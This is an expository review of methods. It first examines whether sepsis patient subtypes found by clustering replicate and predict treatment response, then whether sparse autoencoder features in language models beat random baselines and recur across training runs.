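The European records did not include "bands", a type of immature white blood cell that helped to define γ, so Yoon and colleagues used the percentage of all neutrophils instead. This changed only one of the 29 variables, but it may have had a disproportionate effect, because a low neutrophil percentage was one of the features of the new group with low blood counts.

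Another possible cause is that each site standardised its own measurements, as SENECA had. The average oxygen pressure in arterial blood was 123 mm Hg in SENECA and 77 in Stockholm. A patient with a pressure of 100 would therefore be below average in SENECA and above average in Stockholm, and could be nearest a different cluster centre for that reason alone.

Patients may also reach hospital at different stages of the illness, depending on the health system. Yoon and colleagues cite two other studies in which sepsis phenotypes from emergency departments did not reproduce well, even within a single hospital, partly for this reason. Differences in arrival time would explain the disagreement, but if the same patient would be classed as α on arriving early and δ on arriving late, the labels partly describe stages of sepsis rather than types.

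Finally, Yoon and colleagues tried only one number of clusters, four. If that is the wrong number, k-means may split or merge the real groups differently at each hospital. Their result is therefore strong evidence against these four phenotypes as universal categories, but much weaker evidence against sepsis subtypes in general. It would help to cluster two random halves of Stockholm's patients separately. If the halves also disagreed, the problem would be the method, and if they agreed, it would be differences between hospitals.

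### Four schemes applied to the same patients

Researchers have proposed more than 100 sepsis subtypes, according to *Uncovering heterogeneity in sepsis* (van Amstel, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023). The team, which included Seymour, applied four well-known subtyping schemes to 522 patients in two Dutch intensive care units. One was SENECA's. Another uses three blood measurements to divide patients into hyperinflammatory and hypoinflammatory groups. The other two, MARS and SRS, use gene activity in white blood cells. MARS has four groups and SRS has two.

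They measured the association between each pair of schemes with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / [n(m − 1)])

Here χ² measures how far the counts of patients with each pair of labels depart from what unrelated schemes would produce, n is the number of patients, and m is the number of groups in the scheme with fewer. V is 0 when the schemes are unrelated and 1 when they match as closely as possible. (The team used a version that corrects for bias.)

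The SENECA phenotypes had almost no association with either gene-activity scheme (V = 0.09 for both). They were moderately associated with the inflammatory groups (V = 0.37), and 64% of δ patients were hyperinflammatory. Even MARS and SRS, which use the same kind of data, had a V of only 0.46 with each other.

In 2019, Seymour and colleagues compared the groups' average characteristics and noted that δ resembled certain MARS and SRS groups, and α resembled others. The Dutch data show that groups can look alike on average while containing mostly different people. However, only 18 of the 522 patients were α or β, so this mainly tested the division between γ and δ. *Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* (2025) applies SENECA's phenotypes to much larger intensive-care cohorts, including 28,621 patients from a Dutch registry, but it also assigns patients to existing groups.

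Because the four schemes have low agreement, evidence for one can't count as evidence for another. More than one of them could still be right. Hennig argues that different purposes call for different clusters, and gene activity and organ damage could both matter for treatment.

### The hyperinflammatory group

The hyperinflammatory group has replicated better. Researchers first found it using latent class analysis in two trials of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition that sepsis often causes, and later found it in other cohorts. These patients have more inflammation, are more often in shock and die more often. *Patient stratification using plasma cytokines and their regulators in sepsis* describes the finding as consistent for ARDS but less clear for sepsis.

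DeMerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data*, looked for groups from scratch in 543 ProCESS patients. A two-class model fitted better than a one-class model (p = 0.01), and adding more classes didn't improve the fit. The smaller class, 12% of patients, had a median interleukin-6 level about 17 times that of the larger class and resembled δ. So a small, very ill group with high inflammation appears again with different variables and methods. This is stronger evidence for the group than assigning new patients to the original phenotypes would be, although patients at the extreme end of a continuum could also form a second class.

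Chanderraj, Bartek and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen characteristics are key determinants of distinct host response phenotypes of sepsis*, tested whether the hyperinflammatory group reflects more than severity. They used an existing model to estimate each patient's probability of being hyperinflammatory, and put 22% of 8,280 intensive-care patients in that group. Within 90 days, 39% of the group had died, compared with 21% of the other patients. Adjusting for severity, other illnesses, age and time to antibiotics reduced the difference from 18 percentage points to about 4.

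Other results suggest that the hyperinflammatory group does have a distinct biology. Patients' estimated probability of being hyperinflammatory explained 28% of the variation in procalcitonin, a protein that rises especially in bacterial infections, while a severity score explained 3%. The median probability was 0.50 in patients with *E. coli* in their blood and 0.14 in those with *Staphylococcus aureus*, although severity scores hardly differed between pathogens. In mice and pigs, changing the type and amount of bacteria produced key features of the hyperinflammatory state. These findings are much more informative than a difference in mortality because they link the group to a possible cause that severity doesn't account for. The group could have a distinct biology without a sharp boundary, though, and some researchers prefer to describe sepsis along continuous axes.

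### Do the groups respond differently to treatment?

A doctor would want to know a patient's subtype mainly to choose a treatment. Martin-Loeches and Zhang stress that a group with high mortality need not respond differently to a drug. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of deaths in every phenotype. At SENECA's 28-day rates, it would reduce mortality from 5% to 4% in α and from 40% to 32% in δ. The δ patients would benefit more, but only because more of them would have died without the drug, and a severity score could have identified them. To show that a subtype matters in itself, researchers need to compare treatment effects between groups in a randomised trial, using a comparison they planned in advance, and then confirm the result in new patients.

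Most of the existing evidence comes from reanalyses of old trials. In DeMerle and colleagues' hyperinflammatory class, 58% of patients on early goal-directed therapy died in hospital within 60 days, compared with 23% on usual care. In the other class, the rates were 16% and 17%. These results fit SENECA's simulations but don't independently confirm them, because both analyses used ProCESS. The comparison included only about 45 hyperinflammatory patients, and the difference in treatment effect between the classes was borderline (p = 0.05) and not significant after a year. The severity score did not predict who would be harmed, which gives some reason to test the finding again.

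Radke and colleagues expected γ and δ patients to benefit most from selenium, but found no robust effect in any phenotype. The 2026 review *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* lists several treatments that reportedly helped γ or δ patients, including activated protein C for γ. But Seymour and colleagues found no significant difference between phenotypes in their trial of that drug.

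Results for the hyperinflammatory group are also mixed. Simvastatin seemed to help these patients in one trial of the lung condition, but rosuvastatin, a similar drug, showed no difference between the groups in another, according to *Artificial Intelligence- and Machine Learning-Assisted Subphenotyping for Personalized Immunotherapy in Sepsis*. Chanderraj and colleagues reanalysed data from 449 patients in a trial of a device that removes bacterial toxins from the blood, and found that treated hypoinflammatory patients had worse survival.

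A few studies have preplanned subtype analyses. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, a 2023 trial protocol, includes a test of whether a standard set of treatments given within the first hour works better for γ and δ patients. The protocol describes the four phenotypes as previously validated, though the European re-derivation did not yet exist.

The most encouraging recent trial, ImmunoSep, selected patients by one or two immune measurements rather than by cluster, and gave them either a matching drug or a placebo. Those with very high ferritin, a sign of an overactive immune response, could receive anakinra, which dampens inflammation. Those with signs of a suppressed immune system could receive interferon gamma, which stimulates it. Organ function improved by the required amount in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of those on placebo, but deaths at 28 days did not differ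 significantly. *Dynamic trajectories of sepsis-induced immunoparalysis* describes the trial as a proof of concept that needs replication.

*Immunotherapy for sepsis* also reports that a substantial proportion of the patients did not fit neatly into either immune category. ImmunoSep compared each drug with a placebo only in the patients the drug was meant for, so the trial can't show whether the measurements were necessary. Patients with different results might have benefited just as much.

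## Do trained dictionary features score better than random ones?

Researchers can test patient clusters against simulated patients who have no subtypes. An equivalent test for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is harder to design, because a dictionary feature depends on the text, the network that processes it and the SAE itself. One team has randomised the network, and another has fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Several teams, including the second, have trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. Trained features usually score better than random ones, but the difference is small on some of the most widely used measures.

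### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. In the table below, an embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token it reads.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
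|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Partly re-randomised | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Learned |

Each dictionary had 64 features per activation dimension, and 32 features could fire on a token. The team drew 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and used the fuzzing test to measure how well the descriptions predicted when the features fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored near chance. In many cases, the SAEs also reconstructed the randomised networks' activations about as well as the trained network's.

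The features from randomised networks are easy to describe because many of them fire on a single word. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature fired on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a re-randomised version, another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and "stark raving". The description "the word trainers" would predict the first feature's firing almost perfectly, so a high score would be correct, even though the network has only passed on the identity of the current word.

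Random weights don't destroy this information. A token starts from the same embedding each time, and each layer adds its output to a running total that still contains the embedding. Even multiplying the activations by a random matrix can leave their sparse structure intact. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a matrix W gives

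Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the sparse code z has not, so an SAE could still be trained to recover it. Random networks may even add sparsity. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could reconstruct a random network's outputs with a sparser code than its inputs, including when the inputs were Gaussian noise.

The auto-interpretability score hides a difference that another measure reveals. For each feature, the team calculated the entropy of its firing across tokens:

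H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's firing that falls on token t, in the passages where it fires most strongly. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was usually lower and showed no such rise.

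The control's features also had high entropy, but they fired on many unrelated tokens and descriptions fitted them badly, so high entropy alone doesn't make a feature meaningful. Some of the trained model's features fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, whereas in the randomised versions, descriptions generally fitted worse as the firing spread over more tokens. Low entropy doesn't prove a feature is spurious either, since a trained network may well need to represent individual words.

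Earlier studies found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported that auto-interpretability scores separated the two in a one-layer model. This is compatible with the Pythia results, where the randomised versions scored relatively badly in the smallest models and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because its concepts tend to be rare and tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The chess researchers could also compare features with the actual board position, which is a more demanding test than asking whether a description fits.

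A high average auto-interpretability score therefore rules out the null hypothesis that features fire without any consistent relation to the text, but not the one that the network has learned nothing. The score is also insensitive to some large differences between SAEs. On the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only two features per dimension and at most four features firing at once scored about as well as the standard ones, although they reconstructed the activations much worse. Heap and colleagues claim only that this average score can't show that SAEs have found learned features in trained networks, not that SAEs fail to find them.

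### Activations made from known features

With artificial activations, researchers know which features an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 dictionary features and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

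The four designs tested differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input, and BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activations without using the larger ones.

When all the underlying features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. In BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

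Because the dictionary is so large, it can reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If an encoder then chose the best direction for what remained, and repeated this 20 times, it would account for most of the vector without using any correct directions. An ordinary SAE can't do exactly this because it chooses all its directions at once, but training can adjust the directions to compensate.

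Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which the most common features fired on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. As mentioned earlier, three designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK explained about as much of the variance and recovered 43% of the features.

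These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firing, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. So the SAEs accounted for typical inputs better than one would guess from the percentages. But a researcher looking for a rare sign of danger would care a lot about the features the SAEs missed.

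The test is also unusually hard because its features interfere with each other a lot. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.36. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where the closest neighbour has an average cosine of only 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much as these in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. Still, TopK's 99.9% shows that the features in the harder test were recoverable, at least when all were equally common.

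*SynthSAEBench* is more realistic in other ways. Some features tend to fire together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does. The SAEs had only 4,096 dictionary features, because real networks probably represent more features than any dictionary can hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each dictionary feature to the underlying feature with the most similar direction and compared when the two fired, using the F1 score:

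F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the dictionary feature's firings that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the underlying feature's firings that it catches. The best design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall were both 0.88, a dictionary feature would miss 12% of the underlying feature's firings, and 12% of its own firings would be wrong. That score is far better than chance, but classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

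A design called Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but matched the underlying features poorly. Like the imaginary encoder above, it picks dictionary features one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. When the researchers represented the 16,384 features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it was exploiting chance overlaps between directions.

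The two teams got conflicting results about which designs work best. Among the five designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared, Matryoshka recovered features best. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka came last. TopK, which the other team had not tested, came first. The teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, so some of the failures may come from the SAEs' training rather than their design.

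Both tests assume that each feature is a single direction, the case SAEs were designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails these tests is unlikely to work on a real network. Even one that passes could still fail there, because nobody knows how many features a real network has or how they are related.

### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest. They used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, and compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

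- In the frozen decoder, the directions dᵢ stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights wᵢ that determine a feature's firing stay random. Only the firing thresholds and the directions can change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but their cosine with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

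Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, the team used two tests of whether features correspond to concepts. The probing test selects the single dictionary feature that best detects a concept, such as a language or a profession, and measures its accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

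The table shows the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the spread of the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
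| Frozen encoder, uniformly random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. However, no single baseline does so on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matches trained SAEs at editing and nearly matches them on auto-interpretability (0.88 against 0.90), but it is clearly worse at probing. A fully frozen decoder nearly matches them at probing but is much worse at editing and reconstruction.

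The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction at a cosine of 0.8 from its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction's cosine with an underlying feature can be nearly 30 times that of a random one. This weaker alignment may be enough to do well at editing, even though the team correctly calculates that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, whereas fixing the directions completely reduced it to 0.56. Much of the performance therefore seems to come from the small movement that the limit allows.

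The auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines had a fully trainable encoder, so their features did not fire at random. The frozen encoder baseline is a better null model for these two scores, and its difference from the fully trained SAE is larger. In the BatchTopK version, only about 30% of its features had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

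Even so, the frozen encoder scored well above chance at probing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random features, some will correlate with almost any concept. The depression researchers were similarly likely to find chance matches when they searched 33,000 brain connections for those that correlated with symptoms. Finding one dictionary feature that detects French is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept of French, unless that feature detects French much better than the best of an equal number of random features.

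The editing score should be compared with the score for an edit that changes nothing. That score is about 0.5, because such an edit would fail to move Paris to Japan but would leave every other fact intact. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 at editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527, so a baseline for that model could hardly score much lower. In the Gemma results above, the frozen decoders score close to 0.5, and the trained SAE scores well above it.

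Across both models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are not necessarily ties.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also get most of their explained variance from directions close to their random starting points. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. However, they measured movement only after 5% and 10% of training, so this doesn't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

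The experiments show that a good score on these measures does not establish that an SAE has learned the right features. They do not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and the team describes the work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs. The team recommends that anyone who proposes a new design also train all three baselines and compare the design with them on each measure separately.

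### How much the benchmarks vary anyway

Differences of a few hundredths mean little unless we know how much the scores vary by chance. Many of these tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite built for comparing SAEs on the same measures. Chanin, who helped write SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

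One check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the test itself. We can be confident that a difference between two single scores is real only if it is at least about 0.016 for auto-interpretability, or about 0.035 for probing with one feature. The probing gap between the trained SAE and the better frozen decoder in the table is 0.029, which is too small to detect reliably with a single run of each. Averaging three runs helps, but differences between training runs add further noise.

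Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training, when scores on a useful measure should generally improve. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained only on examples in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the dictionary features most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the others. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, which would imply that the less trained SAEs were better.

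Tests on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* confirmed the problem. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and added a perfect one, built from the correct directions and firing patterns. With ten features removed, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, the rank correlation between SCR scores and how well the SAEs recovered the correct directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For TPP with ten features removed, the correlation was −0.03. The audit recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

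Probing scores tracked recovery much better, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could have represented. So they help distinguish better trained SAEs from worse ones, even though random features can also do fairly well at probing. But the scores stop being informative near the top. When the probe could use 16 dictionary features, almost every SAE detected single underlying features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine with the correct directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability or editing this way, because artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language.

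Researchers often use these benchmarks to choose between slight variants of one design, so Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which can be high even when an SAE has found few of the right features. The other three are the combined editing score and two versions of a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. On nine of the remaining measures, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained each variant once would probably have picked a winner by chance.

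The comparisons during training all used Gemma 2 2B, so other models might give different results. But the audit suggests that a small improvement on one of these benchmarks from a single training run is poor evidence that a new SAE is better at finding features.

### Clusters inside a network

K-means is another comparison, because it works like an SAE in which only one feature fires at a time. In two layers of the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explains 72–87% of the variance. Basic SAEs with many more active features explain a similar share, although better SAEs often exceed 90%. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of several features, since a method that allows only one active feature per token can achieve it.

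Nor does this result show that the activations form thousands of separate groups. If they formed a round Gaussian cloud in the model's 512 dimensions, k-means could explain very little of their variance. Naming one of 16,384 centres takes 14 bits, and information theory then limits the explained variance to

1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512)

or about 4%. The real activations are clearly not a round cloud, but they could be a very elongated one. If a single axis held 80% of the variance, k-means could explain nearly all of that 80% just by cutting the cloud into thin slices along the axis. To show that there are groups, researchers would need to compare the result with Gaussian data stretched by the same amount in each direction, as in the tests for patient clusters.

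In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered dictionary features instead of activations. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped features that tended to fire together, without using their directions. When they made two groups, or "lobes", one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they made three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

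The team tested whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions. They clustered the features a second time, using only their directions, and measured how much each grouping revealed about the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. They conclude that the lobes are real and not a statistical fluke.

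Both tests are strong evidence that features that fire together tend to point in similar directions. But the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how strong the relationship is, because it grows with the number of features. Suppose two groupings each divide 16,384 features into equal halves and agree on 64% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Their shared information would be more than 900 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels, even though they disagreed about more than a third of the features.

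The tests also can't show that the lobes are separate groups. Suppose documents varied gradually from pure code to pure prose, and each feature fired most at one point along this range. Neighbouring features would fire together and could have similar directions, so any division of the range into lobes would pass both tests. Shuffled labels and random directions destroy the gradual variation along with the groups, just as shuffling the questionnaire data did in the study of four autism classes. Repeating the analysis on a randomised network would also help show how much of the relationship comes from training.

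Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues make a more suitable comparison, between the spread of the feature directions and that of a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations. They define "clustering entropy" as the amount by which the real directions are less spread out than the Gaussian, so a higher value means more structure. But they report both that the directions are most strongly clustered in the middle layers and that clustering entropy is lower there, which by their definition would mean weaker clustering. As with SigClust, even a clear result would only rule out a Gaussian distribution and would not show that there are separate groups.

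## Do the same dictionary features return in a second training run?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Researchers can repeat the training with a different seed and check whether the same dictionary features appear. This is a re-derivation, but an easier one than clustering new sepsis patients in Stockholm, because both runs usually use the same network and the same text.

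### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in the next. Researchers have to pair the features before they can compare them. They usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that one run learns features for dogs, puppies and French, and a second run learns features for dogs, French and commas, with these cosines:

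| First run | Dogs (second run) | French (second run) | Commas (second run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Puppies | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs each feature in the first run with the most similar one in the second. Dogs and puppies both match the second run's dog feature. The average cosine is 0.87, and all three features have a match above 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs dogs with dogs and French with French, which leaves puppies with commas. The average falls to 0.67, and only two of the three features have a good match. The nearest-neighbour result also changes if we start from the second run, because commas has no good match in the first.

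Large dictionaries offer many candidates for each match, but a cosine of 0.7 is still very unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

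They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The proportion fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This suggests that some features would remain unique to one run no matter how many more they trained, although nine runs can't establish that.

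Many unshared features had high auto-interpretability scores, so they are not simply noise, although their average score was lower than that of shared features. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and its description was about characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the network uses.

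Runs shared fewer features when the dictionary was larger or when more features could fire at once, and they shared more after longer training. Other studies also find that small dictionaries are more repeatable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs of an SAE with only 15 features matched 93% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that 92% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 54% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also let twice as many features fire at once, which may explain part of the drop. Despite its lower percentage, it had almost 18,000 matching features, about five times as many as the middle one.

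### A score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report how consistent their features are across training runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error, and they propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|

Here aᵢ is a direction in the first dictionary, π is a one-to-one pairing, and a′_π(i) is the partner of aᵢ in the second dictionary. The score is the average cosine under the best pairing, ignoring signs. In the example with dogs and commas, it is 0.67.

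To test whether agreement between runs indicates correct features, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. The TopK design matched the known features with an average cosine of 0.97. The standard design, which penalizes activity, reached only 0.63. In so few dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs did little better than chance. For both designs, agreement between runs rose and levelled off along with the match to the known features.

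The two measures gave different results when the dictionary was too large. With 80 known features and 160 dictionary features, the SAEs' average match was 0.95 with the known features but only 0.77 with each other. The first average includes only the 80 best dictionary features, while the second includes all 160, and the spare ones can differ from run to run. So a low score for a whole dictionary doesn't show that its best features are wrong.

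On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of 0.80, while random directions would score about 0.14. The 0.80 is slightly optimistic because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. Similarity between runs depended heavily on how often features fired. Features that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while those that fired more than about 27,000 times per million averaged 0.96.

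Paired features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of all pairs, and below 2 for the least similar pairs.

Song and colleagues also prove that TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary, except for the order and scale of the features. But the proof assumes perfect reconstruction and data that cover a vast number of feature combinations. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem explains why consistency is possible but doesn't guarantee it in practice.

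### Why published rates disagree

Earlier studies found more agreement between seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, previous work on GPT-2 found that standard (ReLU) SAEs trained with different seeds shared over 90% of their features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), for example, used the nearest-neighbour rule and found that ordinary SAEs learned similar features from different seeds.

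The looser rule may have raised the earlier rates, but it can't fully explain them, because ReLU SAEs still shared more features than TopK ones when Paulo and Belrose applied their own strict rule to GPT-2. They also note that the earlier dictionaries were smaller than theirs. Size doesn't fully explain the result of Braun and colleagues, whose dictionary began with 46,080 features, although in one layer only about 26,000 still fired after training. Studies also differ in whether they count "dead" features, those that no longer fire, which could change the rates considerably.

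Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK among the most consistent designs and the standard SAE well behind. This is partly because many of the standard SAE's features rarely fired, which lowered its average. Song and colleagues also cite the 30% as a result for standard SAEs, although it came from TopK. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) discusses this conflict but does not resolve it.

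The matching rule alone can greatly change the share of features that count as matched. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied two matching rules to the same dictionaries. When a feature only needed a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, 48% of features had a match. Under the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose use, 1.7% did. But Paulo and Belrose found that replacing one-to-one pairing with nearest neighbours made almost no difference for their own SAEs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of rate into the other.

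Average cosines are also hard to compare with percentages. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the features return exactly and the other half have no counterpart, or that every feature returns with a cosine of about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, half the features would pass in the first case and none in the second. A published rate therefore means little without the matching rule, the threshold, the dictionary size and the treatment of dead features.

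### Runs that started in the same place

Agreement between runs is also uninformative if the runs were not independent. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models. In 2024, Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers, and reported positive results. DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose, in a personal communication, that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

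With the six evenly spaced patients, two researchers who start k-means from the same pair can find identical groups, while a third who starts from a different pair finds other groups. Likewise, SAEs with the same starting weights can't provide independent evidence that neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 contain similar features, though the layers may well do so.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained pairs of SAEs on two different collections of text. Pairs that started from the same seed agreed more than pairs that started from different seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in the SAE design they proposed. They suspect this is because many features in that design hardly move during training.

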